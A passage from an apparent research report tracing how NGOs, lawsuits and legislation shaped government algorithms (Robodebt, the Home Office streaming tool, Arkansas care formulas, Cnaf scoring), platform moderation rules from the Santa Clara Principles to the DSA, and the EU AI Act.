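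The British case ended without a judgment. From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" that marked visa applications green, amber or red, partly by the applicant's nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a non-profit legal group, challenged it as race discrimination under the Equality Act. They also argued that the tool's ratings affected decisions in ways that seemed to confirm the ratings. For example, if one in ten applications from each of two countries is flawed, and officers catch 90% of the flawed applications marked red but only 50% of those marked green, they will refuse 9% of applicants from the country marked red and 5% from the one marked green.

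In August 2020, shortly before the hearing, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool, redesign the process, and not use nationality in the meantime. It did not accept the allegations. Given the timing, the lawsuit very likely caused the decision. No judge has ruled on whether the list of nationalities was lawful, so the case set no precedent for challenges to the Home Office's later software. The government's own immigration inspector had described the tool in 2017, so the NGOs did not discover it.

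The Arkansas case was decided on procedural grounds. Nurses used to decide how many hours of home care the state would fund for disabled people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2016 the state began using a formula called RUGS instead, which sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. According to Johnson and colleagues, nobody in the state government could explain why one patient's hours had fallen, and that patient wrote to officials asking them to turn the system off.

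Legal Aid of Arkansas, a non-profit law firm, sued on behalf of several patients. It argued in federal court that the state's letters did not explain the cuts, and in state court that the agency had adopted the formula without the public notice Arkansas law requires for new rules. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary block in 2017, and in May 2018 a trial judge invalidated the rule. The agency tried to restore it as an emergency measure, and the judge blocked that too.

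The lawsuits clearly ended the formula, since the state fought to keep it at every stage. But the state court ruled on grounds that left the agency free to introduce another formula if it consulted the public properly, and in 2019 the agency brought in a different standardised assessment, which a contractor runs. In a 2023 settlement, the state paid three plaintiffs $460,000, with no contribution from interRAI, which had developed the algorithm. Hundreds of other patients received nothing. According to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), Arkansas later adopted an app to verify home care workers' visits. The app recorded a "breach" if a worker left the property on an errand.

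Australia's Robodebt did the most damage of the four, and its fault was simple arithmetic. From 2016 the welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two did not match, and the person could not supply old payslips, it spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13. If the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, this person is due the full A$550 because they earn nothing while on benefits. Averaging attributes A$1,000 of earnings to every fortnight, which cuts the apparent entitlement to A$100. Over 13 fortnights, that creates a false debt of A$5,850.

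The agency left recipients to disprove the debts. The scheme ran for nearly four years despite reviews, press coverage and protest. A royal commission later established that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the legislation, so officials knew of the legal problem before any outsider could have raised it. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and in 2017 a tribunal member held that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. *The Automated Welfare State* describes this as gaming the review system, and puts the share of robodebts that the tribunal corrected at only 0.05%, which would be about 235 of 470,000 debts.

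Two lawsuits forced the government to act. Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful because averaging could not establish that she owed anything. Eight days before the court's order, it had announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. A private law firm, Gordon Legal, filed a class action the same month. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million on 470,000 debts. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement that added A$112 million in compensation, and the judge called the affair a "shameful chapter". The agency now relies on payroll data that employers report for each pay period, so it no longer needs averaging.

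Victoria Legal Aid is a publicly funded statutory body and Gordon Legal is a commercial firm, so neither is an NGO in the usual sense. Activists, welfare groups and people who published their debt letters had made Robodebt a public scandal, which probably helped the lawyers find clients. But the outcome fits the expectation that NGOs matter less where courts let people pool small claims.

### Strong proof, narrow remedies

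Court cases are the best available evidence of what caused a cancellation because it is easy to infer what would have happened without the lawsuit. A government that defends a system for two years and drops it within weeks of losing would almost certainly have kept it otherwise. The judgment also explains what the judges found wrong, whereas an official who cancels a system after a campaign can give any reason or none. However, past wins don't reliably predict whether the next lawsuit will succeed, since NGOs choose disputes they think they can win.

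The legal ground on which a case is won also limits what the winner gets. Judges usually decide only what they need to, and lawyers lead with the argument most likely to succeed, which is often about procedure. The SyRI judges found a breach of Article 8 and did not decide whether the system also broke the EU's rules on automated decisions. In *Bridges* (2020), a British case that the NGO Liberty supported, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force's policies left too much to individual officers' discretion, and it had not properly checked the software for bias. The police could correct both faults without giving up the technology, and they later resumed using it.

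Lawsuits are expensive too. Johnson and colleagues report that the lawyers who challenged Idaho's formula for disability budgets spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time. At a notional $200 an hour, that time would be worth $400,000. The lawsuit restored the budgets the formula had cut to their original amounts, a fuller remedy than in Arkansas. All the cases in the collection that judges or regulators ended took much longer than voluntary withdrawals, often several years.

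### Rulings and lawsuits since 2025

Recent European cases have done more to open systems to inspection than to stop them. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the NGO Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, the program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had asked for the code in 2018, after finding that the program rejected people who were entitled to the discount. The ruling lets outsiders look for errors but does not reverse any refusals. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated credit assessment are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. A company claiming trade secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. An Austrian customer brought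 that case after failing a credit check for a phone contract, so lawsuits by individuals can also set precedents that NGOs later use.

A French case brought a partial victory. France's media regulator, Arcom, identifies internet users who download pirated works by linking internet addresses to names, then sends them warnings. According to *Protecting copyright from piracy*, published by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, the digital rights NGO La Quadrature du Net and three other organisations asked the court to annul the decree that allows this. In April 2026, more than six years after they filed the case, the court ruled that the system needed review. But as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains, Arcom could still match names with downloads to send the first and second warnings. Most of what an ordinary user would notice therefore stayed in place, although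 the plaintiffs had opposed the whole scheme.

La Quadrature du Net is also leading the French challenge to the scoring algorithm that the family benefits agency, Cnaf, uses to select recipients for checks. Every month the algorithm processes the data of more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). Low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raise a person's score. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État to annul Cnaf's refusal to withdraw the system. Cnaf had not answered the withdrawal request in time, which counts as a rejection under French law. La Quadrature du Net dates that rejection to 16 September 2024.

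The plaintiffs argue that the scoring uses far more personal data than it needs and breaks the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. That rule is the hardest to apply, since a score only selects someone for a check and does not take away a benefit. The Court of Justice made the argument easier in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The plaintiffs also say the scoring discriminates, for example against women, because it targets single-parent families. In October 2025 France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, submitted an opinion to the court supporting this claim. Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026, including EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and the trade union confederation CGT. The plaintiffs expected a hearing that spring.

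Cnaf changed course before then. It had refused to disclose the code of the algorithm in use, but on 15 January 2026 it published the code of a new model that had just replaced the 2018 version. Cnaf presents the model as part of a strategy based on trust, with an ethics committee and a charter on algorithms. Minutes of a working group from November 2025 suggest that the lawsuit also mattered. Participants noted a high risk of litigation in Europe over models that target people, and thought a debate about choosing people for checks at random would be hard to avoid (Cnaf, 2025). The minutes are useful evidence for process tracing because officials wrote them before the change and linked their own system to the threat of lawsuits, but they don't show that Cnaf would have kept the old model without that threat.

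Two of the plaintiffs, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and the collective Changer de Cap, also had representatives on Cnaf's ethics committee, according to Cnaf's minutes of June 2025. Siapera and Farries worry that consultation absorbs critics and softens their demands, but both groups kept suing while they advised.

The new model has complicated the case. In February 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that Cnaf had not yet answered a request for the code of the 2018 version, which was in use at the time of the disputed refusal. A ruling against that version alone would condemn software that Cnaf no longer runs. The plaintiffs partly anticipated this in December 2025, when they submitted an internal Cnaf study that covers both models and, by their account, acknowledges discriminatory effects. Cnaf calls the new algorithm more transparent. In its annual results, it reported detecting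 €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024, but the old model was still in use in 2025, so the increase does not show how well the new one works.

Even if a court ruled against the algorithm, police officers could still ask for checks on benefit recipients. La Quadrature du Net (2026) says they do so several thousand times a year without having to give a justification. In November 2026 the NGO filed a separate lawsuit against the protocols and legislation that allow police and welfare offices to exchange information about recipients.

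## Content moderation: from NGO principles to company policy and EU law

Since 2018 Facebook has let users appeal the removal of individual posts, and in the EU it must also tell them why it removed a post. No court ruling forced these changes, so their causes are harder to establish than the cause of SyRI's cancellation. NGOs had called for both changes in published principles, but governments had made similar demands, and some companies had begun making such changes before the best-known principles appeared.

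Process tracing can help to separate these explanations, but only if the evidence is much more likely under one of them than under the others. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that NGO principles were the source of the appeal rules in the DSA. Finding a right of appeal in the DSA is perhaps 90% likely if they were and 80% likely if they weren't, because other laws already contained one, so finding it raises the researcher's confidence only from 50% to 53%. An unusual phrase shared by the NGO principles and the DSA might be 20% likely if legislators had copied it and 1% likely otherwise, so finding it would raise confidence from 50% to 95%. Dates can also rule out an explanation, because a text published in May cannot have caused a change that a company made in April.

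### Three texts compared

In March 2015, civil society groups from several continents published the *Manila Principles on Intermediary Liability* (2015). Intermediaries are companies that carry or host other people's content, such as internet providers and social networks. The groups' central demand was that no law should require intermediaries to restrict a post unless an independent court had found it unlawful. Stanford CIS (2015), an internet law centre, called this "an extreme position" because more and more countries were letting administrative bodies order removals.

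The Santa Clara Principles do not address that question. Their drafters accepted that platforms enforce their own rules, and asked them to do it fairly. According to beSpacific's *Advocacy Groups Push Tech Companies To Be More Transparent and Accountable*, work on the Principles began at a conference on content moderation in Santa Clara, California, in February 2018. The drafters, who included EFF, the ACLU of Northern California, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), New America's Open Technology Institute and several academics, released them on 7 May. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Santa Clara Principles Open Consultation Report* (2021) reprints the original text, and the Council of the European Union published the final wording of the DSA, so the two texts can be compared demand by demand.

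| Demand | Manila Principles, 2015 | Santa Clara Principles, 2018 | DSA, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Reports on all restrictions, including those that governments, courts or private complainants requested | Posts and accounts flagged and removed, by rule, format, source of the flag and location, ideally every quarter | Article 15: reports at least yearly, by type of violation, detection method and restriction, with complaints, reversals and the error rate of automated tools. Article 24: platforms also send their statements of reasons to a public database |
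| Notice | A visible notice of what the company restricted and why, and normally a hearing beforehand | The post, the exact rule, how the company found the post and how to appeal | Article 17: the restriction, the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and how to appeal |
| Appeal | A way to have company decisions reviewed, and reinstatement if the user wins | Review by a person who took no part in the first decision, with new information allowed and reasons given | Article 20: free complaints for at least six months, which software alone may not decide, and a reasoned answer |
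| Who decides what is illegal | Only a court | No position | Article 16: the platform, after a notice from anyone |

On some points the DSA gives users more than the 2018 Santa Clara Principles recommended. Platforms must also give reasons when they demote a post or stop paying an account, and people who reported a post can complain if the platform keeps it up. Article 21 lets users take disputes to outside bodies, which the Principles mentioned only as a long-term possibility. These bodies' decisions do not bind the platform, but the platform pays the fees if the user wins.

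The DSA is weaker in other places. It requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise appeals, but does not bar the person who removed a post from reviewing the appeal. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, calls the DSA's approach due process regulation for companies, and stresses that it remains a form of market regulation.

### What companies did, and when

Some changes came too early for the Santa Clara Principles to have caused them. In December 2017, YouTube promised a regular report on its removals, and it published the first in April 2018. According to *Assessing YouTube, Facebook and Twitter's Content Takedown Policies* (Singh, 2019), no platform had previously released such data on removals under its own rules. Soon afterwards, Facebook published its internal moderation guidelines and let users appeal against the removal of individual posts. Previously, they could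 appeal only over pages and groups.

The principles were still unpublished, but NGOs had requested reports in the Manila text three years earlier, and company staff had attended the February conference where the drafting began. Each side knew what the other was planning, so the companies may have anticipated the demands, or the drafters may have asked for what they knew the companies could deliver.

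Better evidence of NGO influence comes from later in 2018, when a coalition that included several of the drafters wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg asking Facebook to allow appeals under all of its rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says the letter partly succeeded and that Facebook then extended appeals to most of its policies. Facebook had already said in April that it would allow appeals for more types of violation, so the letter probably sped up or widened an existing plan.

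Singh's scorecard, published a year after the principles, shows which demands the three largest platforms had fully met:

| | Recommendations | YouTube | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 20 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Notice | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Appeal | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The platforms did worst at publishing removal figures, which outsiders would need to check how the other principles were working. Appeals give users a reason to be satisfied, while detailed removal figures mainly help critics.

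More platforms endorsed the Santa Clara Principles than followed them. *Who Has Your Back?* (Crocker, Gebhart et al., 2019), EFF's yearly rating of technology companies, found that 12 of 16 platforms had endorsed the principles. Eleven let users appeal removals and suspensions, but only four gave users meaningful notice, so some users could appeal decisions they might never hear about. Reddit was the only platform to publish the number of appeals it received and the only one to meet all six of EFF's criteria. The Santa Clara Principles' *Toolkit for Social Media Companies* later acknowledged that very few platforms had followed through.

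EFF gave credit only for practices that at least one major company had already adopted. Its rating could therefore press other companies to adopt those practices, but it could not introduce new ones. The raters were also judging the success of principles their own organisations had helped to write. New America has a conflict of interest on the companies' side as well, since Apple, Facebook, Google and Twitter fund its work, as it discloses.

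The voluntary gains proved fragile when the pandemic began in March 2020. Platforms sent moderators home, relied more on software, and in some cases suspended appeals. In the same period, EFF and its partners reopened the principles and received nearly 30 detailed submissions from about 18 countries. Facebook's submission suggested that companies describe how they hire and train moderators instead of publishing statistics about them. More than a dozen groups, including Ranking Digital Rights (2021), worked on the revision, which was published on 8 December 2021. It extended the principles to advertisements and to posts that a platform ranks lower but does not remove. The drafters considered including recommendation systems but decided this was unworkable.

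### Where the EU got its rules

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) is the most obvious rival source to the Santa Clara Principles. It was in force by October 2017, seven months before the Principles were published. It required large social networks to publish a report every six months if they received more than 100 complaints a year, and to give reasons for their decisions to both the complainant and the author of the post. The law, which NGOs opposed, thus imposed versions of two of the Principles' three demands, numbers and notice. Germany did not add a right to have decisions reviewed until 2021.

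The Commission also had earlier texts of its own to draw on. In March 2018 it recommended that hosting companies tell users about removals, let them object through a "counter-notice" and publish regular reports. Husovec traces the DSA's trusted flaggers, expert bodies whose reports get priority, to the same recommendation and to a 2017 Commission paper. The DSA's wording also suggests that it drew on EU texts. Articles 17 and 20 use the terms "statement of reasons" and "internal complaint-handling system", both of which a 2019 EU regulation on how platforms treat business customers already required. The Santa Clara text uses "notice" and "appeal" instead.

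NGO answers to the Commission's consultation on the planned law could have shown that transparency and appeal rules had support, but they cannot have been the Commission's source for these ideas. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2020), which had helped to write the Santa Clara Principles, asked for minimum transparency rules, notice of the reasons for a removal and a robust appeals process. The Commission published its proposal three months later, but its questionnaire had already listed an effective counter-notice system and transparency about content policies among its options, and CDT ticked both.

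CDT did badly on points where it disagreed with other groups and with governments. It opposed legal duties to cooperate with trusted flaggers and to assess the risk of illegal content. The DSA includes both, although only the largest services must assess risk. CDT also asked that platforms not be liable for illegal posts unless a court or similar body had ruled on them, a milder form of the Manila Principles' central demand. Under Article 16, an ordinary user's notice can be enough to make a platform liable if the illegality is clear without detailed legal examination. Legislators therefore rejected the Manila demand, although it had support beyond NGOs. Stanford CIS noted in 2015 that the UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression had repeatedly argued that only courts should make such decisions.

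Demotion is a more promising case for NGO influence. The Commission's 2020 proposal required platforms to give reasons only when they removed a post or disabled access to it. The final law also requires reasons when they make a post less visible. The revised Santa Clara Principles made the same change while legislators were still amending the DSA. According to New America's *The Santa Clara Principles 2.0* (2021), the drafters did not design the revision as a template for regulation, but they included groups that were lobbying on the law. However, users' complaints about shadowbans could have prompted both changes.

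NGO principles probably also reached the DSA through the European Parliament. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) cites the Parliament's resolutions calling for transparency and redress. On this evidence, the DSA's procedures come mainly from earlier EU and German law. NGOs helped to make these procedures common expectations and may have widened them at the amendment stage. Palladino and colleagues attribute platforms' self-restraint to combined pressure from civil society, governments and the media, which fits the evidence better than a direct path from one NGO text to one law.

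### What the disclosures show

The DSA database opened in September 2023 and filled quickly. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) counted 353 million statements of reasons from eight social media platforms in the first 100 days. These were less than a quarter of the total, because shopping services and other platforms also file statements. *Automated Transparency* (2024) examined all platforms over ten days in November 2023 and had 131 million records.

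*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), which covered 156 million statements from the database's first two months, found that TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. X reported using no automation in its decisions, while most other platforms relied on it heavily. These differences may reflect how platforms enforce their rules or how they define a decision, and the database does not show which.

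The largest of these studies, which Charis Papaevangelou and Fabio Votta published in 2025, covers 439 million statements from eight very large platforms. The platforms made the great majority of these moderation decisions automatically and applied them uniformly across the EU. They based their decisions overwhelmingly on their own terms of service and seldom on national law. Under the Manila Principles, restrictions should apply only in countries where a post is unlawful, but a platform that removes a post under its own rules can remove it everywhere.

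The database cannot show whether the decisions were right. Article 24 bars personal data from it, so a researcher sees the category of a removal but not the post. If 1% of the 439 million decisions were wrong, there would be about 4.4 million mistakes, and the records would look much the same. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested 25 real statements, one per platform, against ten questions that a reader should be able to answer from a complete record of a decision. It does not treat the gaps in the statements as a defect, because the database exists to provide transparency at scale. The notices that users receive may contain more, but those are private.

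So far, disclosure has yielded good evidence about the scale of moderation, its automation and the grounds platforms give for their decisions. It also allows sources to be checked against each other. *The DSA Transparency Database* found discrepancies between some platforms' database entries and their own published reports, and X's were the worst. Comparison should now be easier because the European Commission has required a common format for the yearly reports, and platforms published the first reports in that format in February 2026.

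### Myanmar: years of warnings

The first warnings about Facebook's role in Myanmar came from outside the company, which did little about them for years. In 2013 Aela Callan, a journalist on a Stanford fellowship, told a senior Facebook executive about hate speech against Muslims there. In 2015 David Madden, founder of the Yangon technology centre Phandeeyar, warned staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the part that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Early that year, two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. From August 2017 an army campaign drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh.

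The dispute over who first noticed the problem became public in April 2018, when Zuckerberg said in an interview that Facebook's systems had detected messages in September 2017 designed to provoke violence between Buddhists and Muslims. Six Myanmar organisations, including Phandeeyar, replied in an open letter that they had found and reported the messages, and that Facebook had no working system of its own. Zuckerberg apologised by email within days. This is unusually good evidence that the organisations were first, because Facebook's chief executive had claimed the credit and then withdrew the claim.

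The letter's effect on Facebook's conduct is harder to isolate. In March a UN investigator had said social media played a determining role in the violence, and five days after the letter US senators questioned Zuckerberg about Myanmar. In August Facebook removed the accounts of the army's commander-in-chief and other officials, the same day UN investigators called for generals to be prosecuted for genocide. The sequence matches the boomerang pattern, with the UN investigators and senators supplying the leverage the local groups lacked.

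Facebook also commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy. When BSR reported in November 2018, Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. By then it had 99 reviewers for Myanmar's languages. It said it was finding 63% of the hate speech it removed there before any user reported it, up from 13% at the end of 2017. That percentage excludes hate speech that Facebook missed.

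In a 2022 test, the NGO Global Witness submitted eight advertisements in Burmese that contained hate speech against the Rohingya, and Facebook approved all eight. Global Witness withdrew them before anyone saw them. Facebook had also refused a request from Rohingya refugees to pay for a $1 million education project in the camps in Bangladesh. The NGOs' warnings eventually led the company to change its staffing and enforcement, but the changes came too late to protect the Rohingya, and the warnings brought them no compensation.

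### The civil rights audit and the boycott

American civil rights groups had more leverage. Color of Change, Muslim Advocates and others pressed Facebook for years over hate speech, discriminatory advertising and the removal of Black users' posts. In May 2018 the company agreed to an audit led by Laura Murphy, a former director of the ACLU's legislative office. In March 2019 it settled a lawsuit by housing and civil liberties groups, agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode. Facebook also banned praise of white nationalism that month.

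The lawsuit's settlement was enforceable, but the auditors could only make recommendations. In their final report, in July 2020, they credited Facebook with progress but called some of its decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights", above all its choice to leave up President Trump's posts about voting and protests.

By then the NAACP, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), Color of Change and other groups had started Stop Hate for Profit, which asked companies not to advertise on Facebook during July 2020. More than 1,000 companies joined. Facebook's share price fell about 8% on 26 June, the day Unilever stopped advertising. That day Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would label posts that broke its rules but stayed up because they were newsworthy, and would ban advertisements that described ethnic groups or immigrants as a threat.

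The boycott did little direct financial damage. Facebook's hundred largest advertisers had brought in 16% of its revenue in the previous quarter. If all of them had left for a month and not made up the spending later, the company would have lost about 5% of a quarter's revenue. Its revenue for July to September rose by 22%. Most of its revenue came from millions of small advertisers, who faced Olson's problem because each would lose customers by leaving and none could make a difference alone.

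The campaign may still have influenced Facebook through its share price, the press and its own employees, some of whom had staged a walkout over Trump's posts in early June. Facebook hired a vice-president for civil rights, as the auditors had wanted, and in October 2020 banned Holocaust denial, which the ADL had demanded for about a decade. It did not accept all of the coalition's demands. The George Floyd protests, an election and the audit were also under way, so the boycott most likely affected the timing of changes that several groups were already seeking.

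### Standing channels

Because boycotts are temporary, campaigners have tried to build permanent ways of influencing companies, such as the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which brings together companies, NGOs, investors and academics. GNI grew out of outrage after Yahoo gave user data to the Chinese authorities, who then imprisoned two dissidents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation credits GNI and other efforts with the first company transparency reports, such as Google's.

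The Global Network Initiative (GNI) began in 2008 and Google started reporting on government requests in 2010, so GNI could have influenced Google's decision, but members of the US Congress had also threatened legislation. GNI deals mainly with government demands, and offered little help to users whose posts broke a company's own rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) left GNI in 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, because member companies could not speak openly about US surveillance.

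Ranking Digital Rights works through publicity instead. Since 2015 it has scored companies on what they disclose about their policies on free expression and privacy, and its 2019 index rated 24 companies on 35 indicators. Most companies it had rated the year before improved their scores. But companies that know the indicators can raise their scores by publishing better documents, and there is no comparison with firms outside the index.

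Meta, then called Facebook, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions on particular posts. This idea also came from an academic, Harvard law professor Noah Feldman, who proposed it to the company in 2018. Meta finances the Board through a trust and must follow its rulings on individual posts, but not its wider recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta has carried out or made progress on about three quarters of more than 300 recommendations. Many of these concern notice, such as telling users which rule they broke, which the Santa Clara Principles had already called for.

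The Board's clearest effect followed complaints from Palestinian users and NGOs in May 2021. That September it recommended an independent review of how Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew. BSR carried out the review and concluded in 2022 that the company's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression. Facebook had described the problem as a technical fault. The company could dismiss the complaints, but it had to respond publicly to the Board's recommendation. It could still choose what to do about the findings.

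### Meta's reversal in 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users write corrective notes instead. It loosened its rules on hateful conduct, for instance letting users allege that people are mentally ill because of their sexual orientation or gender identity. It also stopped searching automatically for less serious violations and would act on them only if someone reported them. Meta argued that its systems removed too much content, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes.

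The changes undid part of what civil rights groups had won since 2018, but also addressed a complaint that free-expression NGOs had made for years. EFF welcomed the promise of fewer mistakes and condemned the new rules on hateful conduct. NGOs that had agreed on numbers, notice and appeal had never agreed on how much content a platform should remove.

Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share of Facebook views that went to bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. These are Meta's own estimates under its new definitions, so they exclude insults that it no longer counts as violations. In April 2025, after none of the standing channels had stopped the changes, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing them hastily, without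 publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights.

EU law still requires Meta to give European users reasons, hear their appeals, publish reports and send its decisions to the database. Outside copyright disputes, no US federal law requires a platform to explain or review its decisions. Meta initially kept its fact-checkers outside the United States but applied its looser rules on hateful conduct worldwide, because the DSA does not specify which lawful posts platforms must ban. Europeans can still report a post that is illegal under national law, and Article 34 requires Meta to assess how its rules and their enforcement affect fundamental rights.

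Even the procedural rights are incomplete in practice. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly hard to report illegal content, and that their appeals did not let users explain themselves or supply evidence. Singh had found the same fault in Facebook's appeals in 2019, when the only standard against it was the voluntary Santa Clara Principles. The fault apparently remained in 2025, but a binding law now allowed the Commission to impose a fine. Meta denied breaking the law.

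The duties to report, give reasons and hear appeals remain in force as of December 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission (2025) said it would review all EU digital law for further ways to simplify it, following its "Digital Omnibus" package of amendments.

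## Law-making records: what NGOs asked for and what was enacted

The EU has already changed its AI Act, which NGOs spent more than three years trying to shape, as part of an effort to simplify its digital laws. The Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, sets duties for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, education, policing and welfare, and places few or no duties on most other AI.

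Law-making suits process tracing because each stage leaves a dated text. The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopted their own version, then agreed on a compromise in December 2023 in closed talks known as trilogues. If a demand is missing from the Commission's draft but present in the final law, NGOs may have influenced the change. If the draft already met the demand, evidence of influence has to come from before April 2021.

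### Eleven demands and what became of them

In November 2021 more than 100 organisations, coordinated by EDRi, published a joint statement on the Commission's draft. In July 2023, as the trilogues began, 150 organisations issued a shorter list of demands, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023). The table compares the organisations' main demands with the draft and the final Act.

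| Demand | Commission's draft, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 | Main exemptions and gaps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban live biometric identification in public places | Ban for police, with three exceptions (Article 5) | Ban for police, with three exceptions (Article 5(1)(h)) | Searches for victims and missing people, imminent threats such as terrorism, suspects in 16 types of serious crime; all uses outside policing | Partly met |
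| Ban biometric identification from recorded footage | High-risk | High-risk, with prior authorisation for some police searches (Article 26(10)) | No ban | Refused |
| Ban predictive policing | High-risk | Ban on predicting that a person will offend from profiling alone (Article 5(1)(d)) | Predictions about places; tools that support an officer's own assessment | Partly met |
| Ban emotion recognition | High-risk for police and border agencies; a notice to the people affected elsewhere | Ban at work and in education (Article 5(1)(f)) | Medical and safety uses; police and border agencies | Partly met |
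| Fundamental rights impact assessments before use | None | Required of public bodies and some companies (Article 27) | Most private companies; no duty to consult the people affected | Partly met |
| Public register of high-risk systems | Makers register (Articles 51 and 60) | Makers and public bodies register (Articles 49 and 71) | Private users; a closed section for police and migration agencies | Partly met |
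| Complaints, representation and remedies | None for individuals | Right to complain (Article 85) and to have a decision explained (Article 86) | NGOs can represent people only in consumer cases | Partly met |
| Accessibility for disabled people in all AI systems | Voluntary codes | Required of high-risk systems (Article 16) | All other systems | Partly met |
| Ban risk-scoring and forecasting in migration | Some uses high-risk | Some uses high-risk (Annex III) | Forecasts of migration; EU migration databases until the end of 2030 | Refused |
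| Limit surveillance for national security | Only military systems outside the law | All national security systems outside the law (Article 2(3)) | n/a | Refused |
| Stop makers from deciding whether their own systems are high-risk | Every system on the list is high-risk | Makers may exempt systems they judge to pose no significant risk (Article 6(3)) | Exempted systems must still be registered | Refused |

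The law fully met none of the coalition's eleven demands and partly met seven. Five of the partial gains (predictive policing, emotion recognition, impact assessments, remedies and accessibility) came after the Commission's draft. Lawmakers refused the other four demands, and on two of them, national security and self-classification, the final law was weaker than the draft.

These verdicts depend partly on how much the coalition asked for. It wanted total bans, so even a substantial restriction counts as "partly met". A group with modest aims would have scored better under the same law. The coalition itself was critical of the outcome. *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis by Amnesty International and ten other contributors from organisations such as EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, calls the partial bans an important signal but warns that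 their loopholes could make some forms of mass surveillance look legitimate.

The exemptions matter most when similar software has different users. Suppose a company uses a high-risk program to rank job applicants, a city uses one to decide who gets a benefit, and a border agency uses one to score asylum seekers. The company does not have to assess the program's effect on fundamental rights or register its use. The city must do both and publish a summary of its assessment. The border agency must also do both, but the public will not see the results, so the agencies most able to harm people are the hardest for outsiders to check.

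The ban on predictive policing would not have stopped PredPol, which made predictions about places and did not profile individuals.

### Impact assessments: the best case for NGO influence

A fundamental rights impact assessment is an analysis that an organisation writes before using a high-risk system. Under Article 27, it must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, who will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs.

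NGOs claim credit for this clause. *Packed with loopholes* (2024), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and two partner groups, states that civil society "successfully convinced EU institutions" of the need for it, and the joint analysis uses nearly the same words. The sequence of texts supports their claim. The Commission's draft had no such duty, and the November 2021 statement asked for one. Parliament's version of June 2023 applied it to nearly every user of a high-risk system and gave representatives of the people affected six weeks to comment. The final Act kept the assessment but dropped the duty to consult and exempted most private companies.

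Impact assessments predate the EU's AI Act. The GDPR already required them for data protection. In 2018 AI Now proposed them for government algorithms, modelled partly on environmental assessments, and Canada introduced them for federal agencies in 2019. In July 2021 Utrecht University published a human rights assessment for algorithms, commissioned by the Dutch interior ministry. In September 2023 more than 100 academics also appealed to the AI Act's negotiators to keep the clause requiring fundamental rights impact assessments. NGOs most likely helped to get this existing tool into the Act, but could not keep the provisions that would have given them a formal role in using it.

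ECNL also points out that organisations must list the possible harms but have no clear duty to prevent them or judge whether they are acceptable. A welfare office could record that its software may wrongly accuse single parents, describe how they can appeal, and still start using it. Other laws, including the GDPR and the ban on discrimination, might forbid that, but somebody would have to bring a case.

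### The biometric ban and its other authors

The biometric ban has a more complicated history. The Commission considered banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years in a draft policy paper that leaked in January 2020, but removed the idea before publication. NGOs launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign in November 2020. In January 2021, about 60 of them wrote to the Commission asking for "red lines" against uses that no safeguard could make acceptable.

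A draft of the Act that leaked in mid-April 2021 would have let police identify people in public with prior authorisation. Forty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission the next day to demand a ban, and the version published on 21 April contained one, with exceptions. A change within a week is good evidence that outside criticism mattered. The letter was the most immediate pressure, but NGOs had been demanding the same ban for months.

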